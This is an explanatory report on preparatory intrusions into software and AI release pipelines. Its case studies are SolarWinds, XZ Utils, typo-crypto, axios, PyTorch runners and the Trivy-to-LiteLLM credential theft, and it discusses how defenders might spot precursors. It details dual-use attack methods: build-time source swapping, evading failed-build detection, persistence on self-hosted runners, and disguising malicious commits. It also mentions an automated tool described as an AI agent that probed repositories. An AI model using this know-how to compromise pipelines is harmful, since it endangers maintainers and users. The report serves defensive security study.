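# Detecting preparatory intrusions into AI development and release pipelines

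## What is a preparatory intrusion into an AI release pipeline?

A preparatory intrusion is unauthorised or deceptive activity that makes a later attack possible, or tests whether it would work, before any harmful release. Most software reaches its users through an automated pipeline in which developers write part of the code and borrow the rest, machines assemble and test the result, and a public store distributes the finished files. In a software supply-chain attack, someone alters the software somewhere in that pipeline, and users install the altered copy themselves because they trust its source. Attackers often release the harmful copy only late in the attack. They may first spend days or months stealing credentials, checking what those credentials open, or making changes that do no damage, as the group that broke into the software company SolarWinds did before it shipped its backdoor.

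The pipeline is the chain of systems that turns source code, data and dependencies into a published release. Any file that goes in or comes out is an artefact. Who trusts whom along the pipeline affects where an intruder can prepare and what a defender could notice.

### One release, from commit to installation

The maintainers of an imaginary Python library for running language models publish it on PyPI, the main Python registry, which is a public store from which people install packages. They keep the source code on GitHub, a code-hosting service, in a repository, which holds the files and the history of every change to them. When a developer fixes a bug, they record the edit as a commit. People without write access can propose a commit through a pull request, which a maintainer accepts or rejects.

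Everyone downstream trusts the people with write access and, in practice, whoever controls their accounts. Even an honest maintainer can publish malicious code. TechRadar's *GitHub hit with another major attack* recounts how attackers got malicious commits into the repository of a project named Tiledesk in May 2026. They never accessed the maintainer's account at npm, the JavaScript registry, but over three days he unknowingly published backdoored versions from the compromised source.

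The library also uses other people's code, which has dependencies of its own, and the maintainers trust the authors and pipeline behind each dependency. Under SLSA, an industry specification that grades how well a project protects its source and builds, an artefact's grade is independent of its dependencies' grades, so a library can have a high grade and still rely on a neglected package.

After each commit, a continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD) system automatically tests, builds and publishes the software. A workflow file in the repository specifies which steps to run and what event starts them. Many of those steps are ready-made "actions" written by outsiders. GitHub warns that one compromised action in a workflow would have access to all the repository's secrets and might be able to write to the repository. Maintainers who use these actions are therefore trusting their authors,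 as well as anyone who can edit the workflow file.

A runner is the machine that executes the steps of a workflow. GitHub's own runners are clean virtual machines that last only as long as the job. A project can also supply its own machines, called self-hosted runners, and an AI project may do so because its tests need graphics processors. Untrusted code in a workflow can leave a self-hosted runner compromised after the job ends, so users of the next build are relying on every earlier job on that machine having been safe.

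The workflow needs credentials to publish anything. These are passwords or tokens, which are strings that prove the caller's identity to another service. GitHub stores them as secrets, and says that any user with write access to a repository can read all the secrets there. Maintainers can require a reviewer's approval for access to the most sensitive ones. Without that requirement, an attacker who steals a token from one developer with write access can reach every service the pipeline can.

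Once the runner has produced the package, users will want to check that they have the right file. The simplest check is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, which changes if the contents change. A hash can show that a file is the one its publisher uploaded, but not who the publisher was. When attackers uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source AI tool, directly to PyPI in March 2026, the hashes were valid, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* points out.

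A digital signature closes part of that gap by tying the hash to an identity. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed. Long-lived private keys are worth stealing, so PyPI relies on "keyless" signing through a public service, Sigstore. The workflow proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority and receives a certificate that binds the identity to a one-time key. It signs the package and can then discard the key, and a public log records the signing. Users have to trust the certificate authority, but outsiders can audit it through public logs.

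The workflow can also sign provenance, a statement of which source, workflow and build system produced the artefact. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, this statement gives the repository and commit, workflow details, how the build ran and when the record entered the public log.

The last step is uploading the package to PyPI. Under the older arrangement, the project stored a PyPI token, which a thief could use until somebody noticed. Trusted publishing removes the stored token. A maintainer registers with PyPI, once, which repository and workflow may release the package. At each release, the CI/CD service issues the workflow a short-lived identity token, PyPI checks it against the registered details, and the workflow gets an upload token that expires after 15 minutes. Security then depends on the CI/CD service and everyone who can change the workflow.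 PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for trusted publishing advises maintainers to "treat your Trusted Publishers as if they are API tokens", because by default anyone who can commit freely to the repository can also alter the publishing workflow.

At the end of the pipeline, a user installs the library and trusts the registry to serve the right file. The user can also check the file's provenance. The AI library ONNX, for example, gives users a command that confirms that the file is unmodified, that the project's own CI/CD system built and published it, that the signature can be publicly audited, and that the publisher is the expected repository. These checks all concern the file's origin, and PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for attestations (the signed statements) explains that attestations establish where a package came from, but the user still has to decide whether to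 trust that source.

In September 2026, an attacker who could already push commits to an npm package for AI tools changed its release workflow and published a malicious version through trusted publishing. That version had valid provenance, which "attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest," according to the security company CloudSEK, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*.

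### What an AI developer adds to the chain

An AI company has all of these steps and several more, and some of the extra artefacts are hard for a person to read. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the files that hold model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, as large, opaque and hard to inspect. A reviewer can compare two versions of a source file line by line, but comparing two versions of a weights file shows only that the numbers differ. Smaller files also matter, including adapters, which are add-ons that change a model's behaviour without altering its original weights, and tokenizers, which determine how text is cut into pieces before the model processes it.

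Developers fetch many of these files from model hubs such as Hugging Face, which work like registries for models. Some model repositories contain code that runs when the model loads, so loading a model can mean trusting a stranger's code. Using a dataset also means trusting the people who collected and labelled the data. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers tampering with both training data and labels, and lists 22 types of supply-chain threat to AI systems.

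Training jobs commonly run inside containers, packages that bundle a program with the system files it needs. A team usually builds its container image on top of someone else's, called the base image. Dhandapani (2025) notes in *Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security Through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* that pipelines typically do not sign images by default and that many teams skip signing, which leaves them open to unverified base images.

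ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* explains that a gateway such as LiteLLM lets developers send requests to many model providers through a single interface. To do this, the gateway holds the providers' keys in one place. These keys also have resale value. Business Standard reports that Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found thieves selling stolen AI access at a discount, in some cases after running up millions of dollars in charges for the victims.

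Coding agents, AI programs that write code and open pull requests, need credentials too, and an agent can access whatever its token allows. LiteLLM's experimental agent platform used a token belonging to the organisation's owner. An attacker extracted the token and gained owner-level access to every repository, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. The agent could have opened its pull requests using a token with fewer permissions.

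### Five kinds of preparation

Preparatory intrusions differ in what the attacker wants from them.

1. Testing insertion means finding out whether a change will get in. In November 2026 someone with stolen GitHub tokens opened pull requests in more than 61,700 repositories to see whether the tokens could write there, as Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports.
2. Testing detection means finding out whether anybody reacts. An attacker with publishing rights might release a version in which only a comment has changed, and wait to see if a maintainer asks about it.
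3. Mapping the target means learning how the pipeline works and where it is weak. HackerBot-Claw, an automated attack tool that Orca Security analysed, searched workflow files across public repositories for risky settings.
4. Collecting credentials means gathering the keys for a later step. In October 2026 two GitHub accounts added a fake "security audit" workflow to repositories that included two AI projects, and it sent the credentials it found to an outside server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*.
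5. Building trust as a contributor means earning write access through honest work. The person behind the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, began with benign commits and won over the maintainer, as Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues recount in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025).

The example of testing detection is invented because a real one is hard to identify. An attacker who submits a harmless change to see whether the pipeline accepts it also learns whether anyone objects, and the two purposes leave the same trace. About nine in ten of the November pull requests were still open when researchers counted them, and the attacker could learn something from that lack of response whether or not they had planned to. Both kinds of test are rehearsals, in which the attacker tries out the insertion or publishing step with a harmless or barely used artefact.

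Mapping a pipeline is a borderline case under this definition. Reading a public file is neither unauthorised nor deceptive, so it becomes part of an intrusion only when the reader uses stolen access or follows up with a deceptive pull request, as HackerBot-Claw did.

Credential theft raises a different doubt, because the thief may never intend to release anything. When the security company Socket reported the October campaign, it had seen no malicious packages on PyPI or the Rust registry, crates.io. Aikido, the company that found the November campaign, judged that attacker to be mainly after CI/CD secrets. A defender can therefore confidently call an intrusion "preparatory" only after the attack it prepared for has happened. Until then, the defender has at most a precursor, an observable trace of something that may or may not lead to an attack.

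### Harmful and unexplained

Credential theft does damage straight away. A script opens files that hold keys and sends their contents to an unfamiliar server, and a detector can be built to recognise that behaviour. The tests and the patient contributor don't give such a detector anything to recognise. The Russian news report *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026) describes how the November pull requests, titled "docs: dependency audit notes", added a small file of notes. A malware scanner would find plain text in that file, and the automated tests would pass. The account behind the request was a real one with real permissions. Every check for harm would correctly come back negative.

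Checking for forbidden actions would not help much either. CloudSEK found no exploited flaw in the September npm attack: "Every action in this report is an authorised action taken with a stolen key." A defender would have to judge intent instead. Lin and colleagues summarise a discussion among 18 industry practitioners, who held that intent can only be inferred from a commit's outcomes, and a harmless commit has no outcome that reveals it. One participant added that a single commit reveals little compared with all of a user's commits over time.

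So the detector has to look for events that nobody in the project can explain. The only thing wrong with the notes file was that the account's owner had not written it. No scanner could have detected that, but the owner could have said so immediately if anyone had asked.

Other unexplained events do appear in telemetry, the logs and event records that systems produce about their own activity. A package's new release may come from a different publisher than all the earlier ones, which anyone can see by checking its attestations. In the September attack, a three-line edit made every push to the main branch start the release workflow. Fourteen minutes later, a second edit let the workflow publish unattended. The November attacker deleted the records of its workflow runs, often leaving only a skipped number in the run history. None of these events is harmful in itself, and each is noticeable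 only when compared with a baseline, a record of what is normal for that project.

Detection is difficult because honest projects also do many odd things. Maintainers hand over to successors, move to a new publisher, or rewrite their workflows late at night, and forget to tell anyone. A rule against harmful behaviour can block what it catches, but a rule about unexplained behaviour can only flag it for review by someone who knows the project. The practitioners at the summit thought the same was true of monitoring builds, where software can flag a departure from past builds but it takes a developer's experience to judge whether the departure matters.

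Attackers also supply explanations for their changes. "Add security audit workflow" is a plausible reason for a new workflow file, and some of the November attacker's malicious commits used the names of bots, which people expect to make terse, unexplained edits. Because an attacker can easily write a plausible title, reviewers have to get the explanation from somewhere other than the change itself, such as the account's owner or an existing release plan. Checking takes time, and it helps only if reviewers get an answer before the harmful release.

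## How have attackers tested a supply chain before attacking it?

The best-documented rehearsal took place at SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks for many large firms and much of the US federal government. In October 2019, intruders sent inert code to Orion customers inside the company's own signed updates. In 2020 they used the same channel to send thousands of customers a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. The evidence is so good partly because SolarWinds let outside investigators examine its build servers and then published much of what they found.

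### The empty class at SolarWinds

ReversingLabs, a company that inspects software files for tampering, found an empty class (a named container for code) called OrionImprovementBusinessLayer in Orion version 2019.4.5200.8890. The library containing it had a timestamp of 10 October 2019. In a version of the library dated 24 March 2020, the same class held the backdoor that investigators named SUNBURST. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* reports that the class had almost 4,000 lines of code.

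The intruders chose a class name that would look familiar and plausibly placed to a developer who came across it. ReversingLabs matched it to a name in a genuine SolarWinds library from May 2019.

ReversingLabs called this first change "clearly just a proof of concept". It believed the intruders wanted to get into the build system, add their own code, and check that the signed result reached customers. Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, reported that SolarWinds sent customers an update containing the test code in October 2019. SolarWinds said in its *FAQ* that this was the first release in which it had seen any activity by the attacker.

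The SolarWinds intruders got in on 4 September 2019 and injected test code from 12 September to 4 November, a span of 53 days. These dates come from a timeline SolarWinds published in January 2021, as relayed in CRN's *SolarWinds CEO*. Cybersecurity Dive also took 12 September from the timeline as the date of the first known test. ITPro's *SolarWinds hackers first breached systems in September 2019* wrongly dates the start of the trial runs to December, although a quotation in the same article shows that customers already had the test code in October. A British reporter might have read an American "9/12" as 9 December, but this is a guess.

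In its first timeline, SolarWinds gave 4 September 2019 as the date of the earliest suspicious activity it knew of, and many accounts still treat that as the start of the break-in. SolarWinds revised the date on 7 May 2021, as TechTarget's *The SolarWinds attacks* records. By then, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, investigators had evidence that the intruders had been inside for at least nine months before the October test. Merrigan and Phillips (2021), lawyers who answered a Senate committee's questions for the company, gave January 2019 as the earliest access that investigators could identify. The investigators could not tell whether anyone had got in before that, because the data no longer existed.

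Nobody has established how the intruders got into SolarWinds, but the company narrowed it down to an unknown flaw in a third-party product, password guessing, or a trick such as a phishing email. Once inside, the intruders stole credentials, read staff email and moved files that the company believes contained source code for Orion and other products. They had plenty of time to learn how Orion's builds worked before they tried to change one.

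The attackers were also preparing outside the company. Unit 42 found that they controlled one internet domain by August 2019 but acquired most of the others between December 2019 and March 2020, after the test had ended. This timing would fit a group that waited for its test result before paying for the rest of the attack. Unit 42 does not draw this conclusion, and the group may have had other reasons for the delay.

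### How SUNSPOT swapped the file

A compiler translates developers' source code into the file that customers run. The intruders put an implant called SUNSPOT on SolarWinds' build server to change the code just before the compiler read it. According to *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, one of the security companies that investigated the breach, the implant checked every second whether a compile job for Orion had started. When one had, it backed up one source file and replaced it with a version containing the backdoor. After the job finished, it restored the original and deleted the backup.

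The malicious source code was therefore in place only while a build was running. SolarWinds found that the intruders had never modified its source code repository, so a developer who reviewed every commit would have seen nothing wrong. The altered library came out of the ordinary build like any other, and the company's signing system then signed it.

All of this was hard to work out from outside. ReversingLabs, which had only the finished files, noticed that SolarWinds' system had signed the backdoored library within a minute of compiling it. That left too little time for anyone to swap the library afterwards, so ReversingLabs concluded that the intruders had changed the source code and let the normal build compile and sign it. It could not tell whether they had changed the code in the repository or only on the build machine. The discovery of SUNSPOT later showed that they had done it on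 the build machine.

Much of SUNSPOT's design was meant to keep builds from failing. A failed build would lead developers to investigate the server, and CrowdStrike thought this would very likely have exposed the intruders. SUNSPOT replaced the source file only if its hash matched the expected one. The attackers also suppressed compiler warnings that their backdoor code might have caused. They seem to have given themselves a way to stop SUNSPOT cleanly, because killing it partway through a replacement could have left Orion's source code half changed.

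SUNSPOT left traces on the build server. A scheduled task started it whenever the machine booted. It kept an encrypted log under a name that suggested VMware, a maker of virtual-machine software, and created extra copies of a source file during builds. Detailed telemetry from the server could have shown a source file changing and changing back within a single build, which few legitimate build steps would cause. None of these traces appeared in the repository, where most of the company's developers would have looked.

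CrowdStrike analysed a copy that the intruders probably built on 20 February 2020, so it can't be the one that ran in October. SolarWinds dates the first insertion of SUNBURST to the same day. Its January 2021 post, *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, calls the injector of that date an "updated version", which implies that an earlier version did the October test. The step numbers in the later copy's error messages don't follow the order in which the program runs, and CrowdStrike suggests that the developers added them as they debugged one part after another. In October, the intruders were probably testing their tool as well as SolarWinds' defences.

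### Fifteen months without an alarm

SolarWinds released backdoored versions of Orion between March and June 2020. The company's chief executive told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021) that only three versions were affected. The intruders removed their code from the build environment on 4 June, so anyone who started watching the builds after that would have found them normal.

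ReversingLabs argued that comparing how successive versions behave would have caught the attack much sooner. To demonstrate, it compared the October library with a backdoored one from May 2020 and listed six notable changes. The newer library could read information about other running programs, change user privileges and shut the computer down, none of which a mature product should start doing unless its developers can explain why. This is good evidence that the method could have caught the backdoor, but the same method would have missed the rehearsal. The October library, the older of the two, already contained the intruders' class, but the class was empty and so added no behaviour. To catch the rehearsal, someone would have had to notice that the shipped library contained a class that was not in the repository, which a second, independent build might have shown.

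The first warnings came from customers. Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, saw its Orion server contact one of the attackers' domains on 29 September 2020. Six days later the server downloaded a malicious program, which the company's security software blocked. The security team isolated the server and told SolarWinds, but thought the incident was a one-off.

SolarWinds later reviewed its support records and found two customer incidents that might have been related to SUNBURST. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies without finding the cause. The second came in November, and again nobody found the backdoor.

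The FBI phoned SolarWinds on 11 December 2020 about an issue it did not yet explain. The next day, exactly fifteen months after the first test injection, the security company FireEye told SolarWinds about the malicious code in Orion. FireEye (2020) published its findings on 13 December. Up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version, although SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them.

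### XZ Utils: preparing in full view

The person or group behind the XZ Utils backdoor gained access by joining the project as a contributor. Most Linux systems include this compression library, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone. In late 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. In 2022, other accounts with little or no history elsewhere complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. These accounts may have belonged to the same attacker, though nobody has proved it. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could commit directly to the repository, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time.

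The project's public history still contains nearly all of the preparation. A busy maintainer had little reason to question the changes below.

| When | Change | Why it looked harmless | What it did for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | A settings file for text editors, sent to the XZ mailing list | Routine housekeeping | Started a record of helpful work |
| November 2021 | A clearer error message in another project, libarchive, that also replaced a safer printing function | A small improvement for users | Weakened a protection, with no known use in the attack |
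| March 2023 | A new contact address at OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service for open-source projects | A new maintainer taking over routine duties | Sent the service's bug reports to Jia Tan |
| June 2023 | Patches from a second name, Hans Jansen, that let the library choose a faster checksum routine at start-up | A real gain in speed | Provided the mechanism that the backdoor later used to take hold |
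| July 2023 | A request that OSS-Fuzz switch that mechanism off during its tests | A compatibility fix | Made it less likely that automated tests would run into the backdoor |
| February 2024 | New binary test files | Compression projects need damaged and unusual archives for testing | Carried the backdoor in hidden form |
| February 2024 | A stray full stop in a check that decides whether to switch on a security feature | A typing error | Left the feature off |

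The test files did nothing by themselves. Linux distributions often build XZ from a release archive, a bundle of source files that the maintainer prepares. Jia Tan added a script to the archive but not to the repository, and it extracted the backdoor from the test files during the build. A reviewer who read only the repository would have seen odd test data and no instruction to use it.

Version 5.6.0, the first with the backdoor, came out on 24 February 2024. It caused errors in Valgrind, a tool that developers use to find memory faults. Two weeks later, Jia Tan released version 5.6.1 with what looked like a fix. The attacker was in effect still debugging the backdoor as it spread through the early-access versions of several Linux distributions.

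Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer and PostgreSQL developer, found the XZ backdoor by accident. While measuring performance on a test version of Debian Linux, he noticed that remote logins were using far too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than before. He remembered some puzzling Valgrind errors, traced both problems to XZ, and warned the public on 29 March 2024, before most stable Linux versions had adopted the backdoored release. The symptoms he noticed came from the finished backdoor, and no monitoring system had raised an alarm during more than two years of preparation.

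As far as anyone knows, the XZ attacker never made a separate trial run like the October build at SolarWinds. Each accepted change showed how closely Collin was reading, so it could have tested both whether the attacker could insert changes and whether anyone would detect them. But several of these changes were also working parts of the attack, so the attacker would have needed them anyway.

### typo-crypto: a test run or a small attack?

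Package registries make it easy to test an attack. Anyone can publish on npm, and an attacker can try a technique on a package that hardly anyone uses. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, reported an example in July 2026 in *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*. It said that a group it links to North Korea put a malicious file into the npm package typo-crypto in March 2025. AWS believes that the same group later compromised two popular packages, debug and chalk, in September 2025. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that this attack affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours. AWS also blames the group for the March 2026 attack on axios, a JavaScript library with more than 100 million downloads a week.

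AWS wrote that the typo-crypto campaign "likely served as a testing ground" for these larger operations. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, was firmer at a press event that CyberScoop covered, saying, "We believe the March 2025 typo-crypto campaign was a rehearsal." He said the small target let the group try its methods "without putting that on the big stage."

Amazon attributes all four compromises to the same group with what it calls medium confidence. That rating does not cover its separate claim that typo-crypto was a test, and the attribution could be right even if that claim is wrong.

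The main evidence for a test is that AWS saw few downloads. A rehearsal could explain that, but so could a failed attack or one aimed at a handful of chosen victims. AWS adds that the techniques match those in the later attacks, but a group's earlier work would resemble its later attacks whether or not it was practice.

The file imitated core-js, a well-known package, and contained a dormant loader, a program that waits for a signal and then fetches another program. When the loader received a particular kind of input, it downloaded and ran further malware for Windows, macOS or Linux. The SolarWinds intruders found out whether they could insert code by using code that put no customer at risk, but anyone who triggered the typo-crypto loader could have lost control of their computer. If this was a rehearsal, it counts as one only because so few people used the package.

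The attribution is hard for outsiders to check. AWS published one domain, one internet address and the hashes of two files. It also listed habits that the campaigns share, including tampered packages, scripts that run on installation, and reused code, but it did not publish the matching code. Many npm attackers tamper with packages and use installation scripts, so those two habits do little to identify a group. AWS also says that the typo-crypto file waited for a certain input before it acted. On 11 August 2026, AWS corrected its post to make clear that the group had tricked a trusted maintainer only in the debug, chalk and axios cases. AWS says the correction does not affect the attribution, but it leaves typo-crypto with one less thing in common with the other three.

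The domain records are better evidence. Researchers investigating the axios attack traced them to a domain from 2025, and from there to typo-crypto. Amazon may also have unpublished evidence. Based on what Amazon has published, the attacks are plausibly linked, but the claim that typo-crypto was a rehearsal is mostly an informed guess.

The malicious file also seems to have attracted little notice when it first appeared. Amazon's report prompted its entry in the Open Source Vulnerabilities database, and that entry has a 2026 identifier. If typo-crypto was a test of whether anyone would notice, the result would have encouraged the group.

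### The package behind the axios attack

The axios attack depended on a second package, plain-crypto-js. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) report in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* that an attacker added this package as a dependency to axios versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4 between 00:21 and 03:20 UTC on 31 March 2026. People who installed either version also received malware that let the attacker control their computers remotely. Microsoft (2026) linked the account that created plain-crypto-js to the infrastructure of Sapphire Sleet, its name for the North Korean group that AWS blames.

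The attack required plain-crypto-js to be on npm by the time anyone installed the altered axios, so part of the preparation was public. If the account had published a clean version before the malicious one, a scanner would have found nothing malicious in it, and the package would already have had a short, harmless history when axios began to depend on it. The three-hour window covers only the axios releases, so it does not show whether a clean version came first.

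Even a clean first version would not prove that the attacker was testing anything. A package with an earlier release looks a little more established than a brand-new one, and the attacker might have wanted only that appearance. The gap between the two versions would help distinguish these motives, since an attacker who waited several days could have been watching for a reaction, but one who waited an hour would have learned very little.

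AWS describes other packages that are harmless when they first appear. Some attackers spread an attack across several packages, with an encrypted file in one and the means to decrypt it in another, and publish the part that triggers it later. Others release a clean package that contacts a server they control, which returns a harmless placeholder until they change it. In both cases, the attacker has already put the means of attack in place and is waiting to use it, so neither is strictly a test.

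### Inferring a rehearsal in hindsight

In May 2026 Microsoft reported 33 npm packages whose payload only profiled its targets. An attacker could use such profiles to decide which companies to attack next, so the packages look like preparation. But a legitimate security researcher might collect much the same information.

Alex Birsan tested companies' supply chains in an experiment he described in February 2021. He learned the names of packages that companies used privately and published his own packages under those names on public registries. Systems at Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies installed them by mistake. His packages reported back the user name, the machine's name and the folder in which they had run, which was enough to show the companies that they had a problem. The companies had agreed to such testing, either privately or through public programmes that reward people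 for finding flaws, and they paid him more than $130,000.

On the registry, Birsan's packages would have been hard to distinguish from a criminal's. The difference was the companies' consent, which a package's code can't show. Researchers sometimes add a note that a package is a test, but an attacker can do the same. Microsoft's 33 packages may well have been the first stage of an attack, but a payload that only profiles its targets doesn't prove that they were.

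Hindsight makes it even harder to judge whether typo-crypto was a rehearsal. Amazon's researchers began with axios and worked backwards through the group's earlier activity. If a group has been busy for years, some of its earlier activity is likely to resemble the attack that prompted the search. It would help to know how many other obscure packages the group tampered with and how many of those led to nothing, but AWS gives no such figures. If there were dozens, typo-crypto was probably one ordinary attempt among many.

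At SolarWinds, more than a resemblance links the October change to the attack. The change went into the same library that later carried the backdoor, through the same build system, and the intruders then filled the class they had left empty. The empty class stole nothing and gave no access to customers, so it is hard to think of a reason for it other than a test. In January 2021, SolarWinds wrote that the October release "appears to have contained" test modifications, but in later updates it referred to the October trial as a fact.

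The overall aim of the XZ Utils attack is undisputed, but the purpose of its individual steps is uncertain. The faster checksum routine really was faster, and much of Jia Tan's other work was useful to the project. The libarchive change might have been an early test of whether a reviewer would accept weaker code, a step in an attack that never happened, or just a careless patch. The finished backdoor didn't use that change, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

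An attacker's motive matters less to a defender when the trace turns up in the defender's own release than when it turns up in a public registry. If a SolarWinds developer had found the empty class in October 2019, they could not have known that it was a rehearsal, or for what. But nobody at the company had written the class, so finding it in a signed release would have shown that someone could alter the company's builds, which would have been reason enough to investigate. A strange package on npm is much weaker evidence, because anyone is allowed to publish one. The defender then has to guess the motive, without a later attack as a guide, which Amazon's researchers had.

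## What came before the attacks on AI software and AI companies?

In January 2024, security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski described how they had got into the build systems of PyTorch, a library used to build and train many AI models. Their first step was to correct a typo in PyTorch's documentation.

### A typing error at PyTorch

Any open-source project that automatically tests pull requests runs code from strangers. GitHub lets maintainers require approval before those tests run, but its default setting required it only for first-time contributors. After a maintainer accepted the correction, the researchers no longer counted as first-time contributors, so workflows in their later pull requests started without approval.

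PyTorch ran some of these workflows on self-hosted runners that it did not wipe between jobs. The researchers opened another pull request, which ran their code on one of the machines. No maintainer had to accept the pull request first, because projects test a change before deciding whether to accept it. The researchers kept their access after the job ended and collected credentials from jobs that used the machine later. Some of those credentials would have let them tamper with PyTorch's releases, but they did not do so.

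The PyTorch researchers' small correction was an improvement, and the maintainer was right to accept it. That one edit was enough because they only wanted to run code on a machine that other people's credentials passed through. Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for about a year before getting commit access, which is a much larger permission.

The researchers reported the problem in August 2023 to Meta, which created PyTorch, and published their account after the project had closed the route. Their main advice to other projects was to use runners that last for a single job and to choose GitHub's stricter setting, under which every outside contributor's workflows wait for approval, even if the project has already accepted a typo fix from that contributor. But a maintainer still has to read each proposed change before approving the run, and may approve a bad one. The research proved that the route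 worked but did not show that criminals had used it.

### From a scanner to LiteLLM

Two years later, attackers found a similar opening at Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. OpenNET's *В PyPI размещены вредоносные выпуски библиотеки LiteLLM* dates the break-in to late February 2026 and traces it to a workflow that Trivy's CI/CD system ran in response to pull requests. The attackers stole a token with write access to the project.

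Aqua discovered the theft, disclosed it in early March and rotated its credentials, which means cancelling the old ones and issuing replacements. The rotation was incomplete and the attackers kept their access, according to Xakep's *Компрометация LiteLLM привела к утечке терабайтов учетных данных* (2026). Missing a single credential can make a rotation fail, especially if the thief can use it to read the new ones.

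The next visible step came on 19 March, when a criminal group called TeamPCP used the project's service account, aqua-bot, to publish a poisoned version of the scanner, v0.69.4. Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also redirected 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's ready-made GitHub action. A tag is a movable label that points to one version of the code, so projects that referred to the action by one of the redirected tags ran the attackers' code at their next build, without any change in their own repositories.

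The poisoned scanner searched the memory of CI/CD runners for tokens, cloud credentials and other secrets. LiteLLM was one of the projects that ran it. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), named three weaknesses that had made the theft possible. The pipeline installed the scanner, Trivy, without pinning it to a version. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment. That environment also held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and two container registries, so a tool that needed only to read code could also read the release credentials.

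On 24 March at 10:39 UTC the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and soon afterwards 1.82.8. They bypassed the project's pipeline, so neither version had a matching release on GitHub. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. Version 1.82.7 ran its malicious code only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that made the code run whenever Python started. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists cloud credentials, database passwords and SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) among the data the malware collected.

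The stolen data went to an address under litellm.cloud, a domain that did not belong to the LiteLLM project. According to OpenNET, somebody registered it only hours before the uploads. The registration was a public precursor, but a company could have used it only by watching for lookalike domains and acting within hours.

Like the XZ backdoor, the malware was discovered because it malfunctioned. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that the package crashed inside Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, found that someone had tampered with both versions. In its first notice, LiteLLM said it suspected that an attacker had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. Within days, LiteLLM concluded that the poisoned scanner had exposed its publishing credentials. With those credentials, an attacker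 could upload under a maintainer's name without breaking into that person's computer.

The malicious LiteLLM releases came almost a month after the theft at Trivy. For most of that time, the preparation took place outside LiteLLM's project. LiteLLM was first exposed when its pipeline ran the poisoned Trivy scanner, at most five days before the attack. The trace this left was a build that had installed a new version of a security tool. Unpinned dependencies are supposed to update automatically, so a maintainer who saw the new version in a build log would have had no reason to investigate unless they already knew that v0.69.4 was bad.

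### Who took Trivy's token?

Published accounts disagree about who stole the credentials, when, and how. Xakep reports that TeamPCP obtained them at the beginning of March by compromising Trivy's extension for the code editor VS Code. OpenNET reports that the break-in happened in late February through the pull-request workflow.

The second version fits the rest of the chronology better. Aqua was already disclosing the theft and replacing credentials in early March, so the attackers must have got in before then. They probably used stolen access to tamper with the extension. A reader who saw both events in the same paragraph could easily think the attackers first got in through the extension.

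Other reports blame HackerBot-Claw, the automated tool that searched public repositories for risky workflow settings. It is a reasonable suspect because it was active in late February and looked for the kind of weakness that Trivy had. Its GitHub account described it as an autonomous AI agent, but whoever ran the account could have written anything there. An ordinary script can search workflow files for a known mistake and open a pull request against each project that has made it. We can therefore infer little from the tool's behaviour about whether a language model was choosing the targets, and even less about whether a person was supervising it.

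Good evidence supports the method and approximate date of the February theft, and TeamPCP's part in the March releases. The thief may have been TeamPCP, HackerBot-Claw's operator, or someone who passed the access on. The evidence does not show that an autonomous AI agent carried out the theft. Aqua would have faced the same problem in early March whoever stole the token, because anyone who holds a token can use it.

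### Did the exposure begin earlier?

In August 2026, two security companies reported on the data the attackers had collected. Hudson Rock obtained an archive of 433,909 files and attributed 118,829 dumps from CI/CD runners to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). CloudSEK counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations in a separate dataset of about 434,000 files, but stressed that it had not confirmed a breach at each one.

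CloudSEK also claimed that the exposure began earlier than the first reports said. Hudson Rock's co-founder, Alon Gal, instead attributed all the stolen data to the 40 minutes when the LiteLLM releases were on PyPI.

If CloudSEK's claim means that an earlier LiteLLM release was malicious, the evidence is against it. LiteLLM audited 20 PyPI releases, from 1.81.3 to 1.82.6, and found that each matched the corresponding commit in its repository. Veria Labs, an outside company, also reviewed 20 recent versions.

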